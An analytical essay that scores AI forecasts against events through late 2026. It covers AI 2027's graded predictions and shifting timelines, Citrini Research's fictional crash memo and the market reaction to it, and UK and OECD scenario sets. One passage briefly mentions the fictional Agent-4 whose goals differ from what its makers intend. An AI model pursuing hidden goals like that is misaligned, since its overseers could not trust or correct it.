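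Lifland accepts some of titotal's criticisms of the model but rejects the broader argument that this kind of exercise has little value. He can fairly say that a flaw in the model doesn't refute the story, because the model didn't produce the story's dates. They came largely from Kokotajlo's judgment in early 2024 that AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps. But that also means the appendix gave the dates less support than readers probably thought. The story would have been a forecast even without the appendix, because its authors offered it as their best guess.

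### The authors' own grades

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. An advance that took six months in the scenario and a year in reality would have a pace of 50 percent. Overall, they put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

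Individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, instead of June as in the scenario.

The overall grade depends on debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which the authors thought less informative than the rest, so they averaged the categories. Counting every prediction equally would have given a higher grade, 75 percent. AI's coding time horizon was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a correct run of their 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph they first published. A critic could insist on the 66 percent figure, because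 the faulty graph was the one readers saw.

A more favorable outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, one month late, or at roughly 80 percent of the scenario's pace. It also notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred. Participants in a separate survey also overestimated progress on SWE-bench, expecting a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, when the real figure was 81.

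Lifland and Kokotajlo use the pace to update their forecast. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the pace of 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This is a sensible use of a detailed scenario, and it wouldn't be possible if the story had no dates. But it assumes that the world is following the story's path and that only the speed is uncertain.

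### Mid-2026 and the return to 2027

The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", shows the limits of measuring pace. In it, the Chinese government begins nationalizing AI research, pools the work of its leading companies and directs most new chips to one vast site. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this chapter "more of a miss" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and think they would probably have heard by August if such a consolidation had happened. China may be late, or it may never do this, and those possibilities have very different consequences for the rest of the story. Some of the chapter's figures were more accurate. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the update reports a gap of about four months on a combined measure of AI capabilities.

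In August the authors also raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey they used. Although they chose that survey themselves, they now wonder whether they should have used another measure, and they may be right that people care more about AI than a year earlier.

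Their forecasts had meanwhile started to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The larger change came in November, when METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy.

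Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they say is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also puts the lead at several months. In August, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such an acceleration by November.

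The five-month lead is uncertain. OpenBrain's speedup applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 says account for about half of AI progress. On that split, an overall factor of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. OpenBrain's factor is about 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so this crude conversion gives a lead of only about two months. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, with the same share due to AI, the factor for algorithms would be about 1.5. OpenBrain has that factor in early 2026, so the real company would be most of a year behind.

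All the forecasters at the project now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In less than two years, Kokotajlo's expected date moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back. Each revision may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but anyone who had made firm plans around one of those dates would have had to change them repeatedly.

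### A condition added later

The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a kind of condition energy modelers would recognize. Until August 2026 the authors hadn't settled whether to assume this. Some of them did, but their supplementary materials implied that they were forecasting what would actually happen. If governments pause AI development in 2027, as the authors are urging, the November forecast will be untested in the same way as a scenario whose assumptions failed.

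That defense is fair for the forecasts that state the condition. It would be much less fair for the original story, in which the authors tried to predict what governments and companies would do. The story includes officials debating a slowdown. If real officials slow AI down in early 2027, the authors will have been wrong about politics, even if they reasoned well about the technology.

The project's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has a later year in its name. Lifland and colleagues refer readers to it for the kind of international agreement they want to follow a pause, so the year isn't a revised estimate of when AGI will arrive. When they published it, their own forecasts were all much earlier than 2040. Because readers had misunderstood the last title, they could have expected some to misunderstand this one too.

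### Claims that nobody can score yet

The predictions for 2025 and the first half of 2026 can largely be checked now, and the results are mixed. Others can be checked at the end of December 2026, including a 30 percent rise in the stock market over the year and a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington. "AI 2027" warned that its forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than afterward, because the later chapters depend on AI speeding up its own development. Those chapters include the theft of OpenBrain's model and the superhuman coder, so accurate predictions so far are only modest evidence for the rest.

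The date of AGI is also still unknown. If AGI arrives in 2029, the title will be off by two years, but the date will be close to Kokotajlo's median at publication. If it arrives in 2027, the title will look accurate, even though Lifland expected a later date when he helped write the story. A single arrival date can't show whether 2027 deserved a 10 percent or a 25 percent chance.

Some claims in "AI 2027" may never get a proper test. The scenario can state Agent-4's goals because Agent-4 is fictional, but researchers can't yet determine a real model's goals by examining its internals. The committee's choice is even harder to test, because real officials facing a similar decision could take only one of the two paths, and the other ending would become a claim about something that didn't happen. Lifland says he and his coauthors tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if making AI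 safe took much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. That could be a warning about how little time governments would have, or it could reflect the limits of five writers' imaginations.

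## AI scenarios labeled as not predictions

The AI 2027 team offered its story as a best guess about the future. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research (2026) published with the investor Alap Shah, also has dated events and invented statistics, but its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini, a small firm that sells investment research, said it wanted to explore a neglected possibility and better prepare readers for unlikely but severe losses.

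The story is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its October 2026 high. AI caused this downturn by working extremely well. Companies replace white-collar staff with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them cut more staff. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers come under pressure and make cuts too.

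Citrini gives an example of why weak demand doesn't slow this down. A company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Meanwhile, AI agents that shop for people compare every price and avoid card fees, which hurts DoorDash and American Express. Software companies then default on private loans, the losses reach life insurers, and by mid-2028 lenders doubt whether even their safest mortgage borrowers can pay.

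Citrini tells much of the story through made-up headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and other real news organizations. It reminds readers only at the end that it is still February 2026. It adds that some of these events certainly won't happen, but that it is "equally certain" machine intelligence will continue to accelerate. The claim about machine intelligence is a forecast, so the disclaimer covers the crash but not the trend that is supposed to cause it.

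### The market on February 23

Citrini published the memo on a Sunday. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1 percent, and shares of some companies in the memo fell much further. The table uses closing prices from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), except for DoorDash, whose figure comes from The Edge Singapore.

| Company | Fall on February 23 | Named in the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No |
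| Datadog | 11.3% | No |
| CrowdStrike | 9.9% | No |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes |
| Ares Management | 7.0% | No |
| DoorDash | More than 6.5% | Yes |
| Blue Owl | 3.4% | Yes |

There was plenty of other news. President Trump had raised a new global tariff from 10 to 15 percent over the weekend, and a snowstorm had grounded thousands of flights. Anthropic had announced that its AI could modernize COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and a new Anthropic tool for finding security flaws was hurting companies like CrowdStrike. In *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Choe (2026) explained the day's drop for the Associated Press without mentioning Citrini.

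The falls in private lenders' shares are weak evidence too. Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before, which was already worrying investors across the industry. Ares also fell twice as far as Blue Owl, although only Blue Owl was in the memo.

DoorDash and the card companies are better evidence that Citrini's scenario affected the market. Citrini had called DoorDash the "poster child" for businesses that depend on customers' habits. Briefing.com attributed the falls in American Express and Capital One to fears that AI would slow spending by high earners, which is one of Citrini's main arguments. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The scenario does seem to have been a partial cause.

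But even if the memo caused the entire fall, that wouldn't prove investors had ignored the disclaimer, because an investor who thinks a crash is unlikely can still have reason to sell. In the memo, the index peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38 percent, which leaves it at about 4,960, or 28 percent below its level before publication. Suppose an investor thinks the index will otherwise stay level. If the memo raises her estimate of the chance of that crash by only about 4 percentage points, a fall of 1 percent is the correct response.

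The falls in individual stocks are harder to explain. If the crisis would wipe out 60 percent of American Express's value (an invented figure), a drop of 7.2 percent implies that investors raised their estimate of its probability by 12 percentage points in a day. That is a large increase for a story with no new data. But investors may have accepted only the argument about card fees, or sold because they expected others to sell. The S&P 500's 0.8 percent rise on Tuesday is consistent with an overreaction, but also with an ordinary week when investors are nervous.

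James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, favored the last explanation. He told Bloomberg that the market was "clearly jumpy" and that the memo had given already worried investors something to focus on, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. He also said he wouldn't have made the memo free if he had expected it to move stocks. The Taipei Times (2026) quotes Shah saying that his investment firm generally held short positions, which gain when prices fall, against companies it expected AI to disrupt. He therefore had something to gain if readers took the scenario seriously, though this doesn't show that he meant to move the market.

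Headlines are clearer evidence of misreading than share prices. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) stated without conditions that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028. IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* calls the memo a prediction in the headline and "financial fiction" in the text. Evidently a writer or editor can know that something is fiction and still present it as a forecast.

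The economist Paul Krugman had a different precedent in mind. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which was also performed as news and also included notices that it was a drama. The comparison flatters the memo's critics a little, because a listener who fled from Martians had a false belief about the present, while someone who sold American Express had at most a poor estimate of the future. (Historians also think newspapers exaggerated the 1938 panic.)

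### A probability, after the fact

In *The AI Disruption*, Aswath Damodaran (2026), who teaches finance at New York University, objects to the disclaimer itself. He argues that a detailed scenario is of little use unless its author gives at least a rough idea of its likelihood. If the crisis is likely, a white-collar worker should change his savings and perhaps his career. If it is unlikely but real, he should consider buying some protection. If it is merely the worst thing Citrini could think of, he can do almost nothing with it. Damodaran couldn't tell from the memo which of the three Citrini meant.

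Within a week, Van Geelen put the scenario's chance at 10 to 15 percent, according to summaries of *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. He thereby answered Damodaran's question, but only after the share prices had moved, and his answer probably reached far fewer people than the memo. His estimate is also much higher than Damodaran's own verdict that the scenario was possible but "not quite plausible".

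In public, Shah described a milder scenario than the one in the memo he had helped write. The Taipei Times reports that in his scenario, companies cut 5 percent of white-collar workers within 18 months. Citrini puts white-collar workers at half of all employment, so that would be about 2.5 percent of jobs. Even if nobody who lost a job found another, unemployment would rise from a starting rate of 4 percent to roughly 6.5 percent. That rate would mean a nasty recession, but it is well below the memo's 10.2 percent.

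Other people turned the scenario into a bet. Kalshi, a prediction market, offered a contract that pays out if at least three of five things happen before July 2028:

- unemployment above 10 percent
- a fall of more than 30 percent in the S&P 500 from its level when the contract was issued
- a drop of more than 10 percent in a year in home prices in any of six cities
- a labor share of national income below 50 percent
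- consumer prices lower than a year earlier

Traders put the chance at about one in ten at first and at over 30 percent by March.

The contract is much easier to score than the memo, but it doesn't test exactly the same thing. Citrini's stock market crash would not meet the 30 percent condition, because Citrini measured the fall from a peak that hadn't happened yet. The contract would still pay out on Citrini's scenario through unemployment, San Francisco home prices and the labor share. More importantly, none of the conditions mentions AI. The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 would have met three of them, because stocks, Phoenix house prices and consumer prices all fell. A trader who expected an ordinary crash could therefore have bought the contract while thinking Citrini's reasoning was nonsense.

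### Citadel's reply

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the reply "systematically debunks" the scenario. Because the scenario was never a prediction, a reply may be able to debunk only some parts of it.

Flight pointed to current data that, in Damodaran's summary, showed modest job losses in software and no sudden jump in companies' use of AI. This is unfair as a refutation, because Citrini had written in February that the feedback loops "have not begun", and in its story the headline figures stay strong for most of 2026. But the data do bear on how likely the scenario was, since it required companies to adopt AI very quickly, and anyone deciding whether to sell would want to know that they weren't yet doing so. The same goes for Flight's historical argument that personal computers and the internet spread slowly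 and didn't cause mass unemployment. Citrini had already replied that earlier technologies created new jobs for people, whereas AI can do the new jobs too.

Flight's economic argument is fair however one reads the disclaimer, because it attacks a claim Citrini did make, that the crisis would follow if AI succeeded. He thought it inconsistent for a huge gain in productivity to do huge damage to the economy. Citrini answers that the gains go to the owners of computing power, and that machines don't buy anything. But the owners can spend or invest the money, and cheaper production should lower prices for everyone else. Demand can still fall short in a slump, as it did in the 1930s, but Citrini doesn't work out how large the shortfall would be.

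Readers can check one of Citrini's figures, its claim that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Citrini writes that white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of that spending, so if 2 percent of them, with average habits, stopped all of it, the loss would be 0.02 × 75, or 1.5 percent. Those workers are 1 percent of all employees. If they all came from the top tenth of earners, who do about half of consumer spending, they would be a tenth of that group, and the loss would be 0.1 × 50, or 5 percent. So 3 to 4 percent is possible, but only if the layoffs are heavily concentrated among the best paid or people who still have jobs get frightened and cut back as well. Citrini assumes some of both. However, both calculations assume that laid-off workers stop all discretionary spending, and Citrini's own example, a product manager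 who goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, presumably still does some.

### The first milestones

Most of the crisis in Citrini's scenario happens in 2027 and 2028, but a few checkable events fall in the autumn of 2026. The results below come from three reports on official US data: EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), and Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The number of unemployed people per opening is a rough calculation that assumes a labor force of 170 million.

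| | Citrini's story | Latest data |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings | Below 5.5 million | 7.739 million |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| White-collar openings | Collapsing | Finance and professional services led the increase |
| Wages after inflation | Falling for most of the year | Down about 0.7% over the year |

Job openings were the highest since May 2024 and about 40 percent above Citrini's figure. Only wages matched the scenario, and that looks like a coincidence. Hourly pay rose 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent, so real pay fell mostly because of inflation, in a year when war cut off much of the Gulf's oil. In Citrini's scenario, workers are worse off because AI has taken the better jobs. Bond investors in the scenario also start to expect weak spending and push interest rates down, whereas economists in December expected the Federal Reserve to raise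 them, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

A defender of the memo could find some support in the November figures. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4.0 percent only because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. An office worker who loses a job and retires early doesn't count as unemployed. Companies also hired slowly while advertising more jobs. But leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and government lost 12,000, which isn't what one would expect if AI were replacing analysts and programmers.

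Citrini's central assumption was that AI would keep improving quickly, and it has. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which persuaded the AI 2027 forecasters to bring their dates forward, suggests that progress has even sped up. But the labor market moved in the opposite direction from the scenario. Despite the disclaimer, this counts against the scenario's step from better AI to fewer white-collar jobs, or at least against the speed of that step. The later part of the scenario remains untested, although unemployment would now have to rise by about a third of a percentage point every month to reach 10.2 percent by June 2028.

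Some of the memo can't be scored. Citrini writes that in 2026 the labor market, "while softening, was not in freefall", which would fit almost any year without a crash. Economists also disagreed about what the November report showed, and one, Carl Weinberg, called it "awesomely strong".

### Two sets written for governments

Governments have mostly asked for several AI scenarios at once. The UK Government Office for Science wrote five for 2030 around the time of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. They differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. The office intended them for testing policy and did not give them probabilities.

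Capability is the easiest of these to compare with events. In "AI Disappoints", the technology improves only a little and investors lose enthusiasm. That scenario already looks wrong on capability, four years before its date, because AI would have to lose abilities it now has. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", very capable general systems spread quickly through the economy and nobody can be sure they are safe. This scenario is closer to late 2026 than was probably expected of any in the set. Capability is therefore already near the top of the range the scenarios cover, ahead of their date.

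Another of the five scenarios, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", is harder to check because it isn't obvious what would count as disruption. Damodaran mentions that the payments company Block announced it would let go of almost 40 percent of its staff and blamed AI. A minister could call that disruption, while a colleague could point to American unemployment of 4 percent and answer that AI had disrupted one company, which may have hired too many people anyway, as Damodaran suspects much of the industry did. Both readings fit the title. A threshold, such as a 10 percent fall in office employment within three years, would have given them something to check, but it would also have made the scenario look more like a forecast.

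The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, from February 2026, is easier to score because its four scenarios differ mainly in the pace of progress. Progress stalls, slows, continues at about its recent rate, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people in most kinds of thinking. The OECD treats all four as plausible and doesn't say how likely each is. It has also published scales that rate AI from 1 to 5 in areas such as language and problem solving, so governments have indicators to watch.

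Ten months later, the stalled scenario looks doubtful for the same reason as "AI Disappoints". METR's estimate points toward the accelerating scenario, but it covers only well-specified tasks at one company, so it is too early to say that scenario is happening. Progress is within the range of the OECD's scenarios, toward the upper end.

The OECD's four scenarios range from no further progress to AI that outperforms people, so almost any outcome in 2030 will fall within them. That breadth protects the OECD from being wrong, but it makes the scenarios less useful to a finance ministry, which has to decide how much to spend on retraining and can't budget for all four futures equally. Citrini's memo ran a far greater risk of being wrong, and for that reason an investor can already learn something from its errors.
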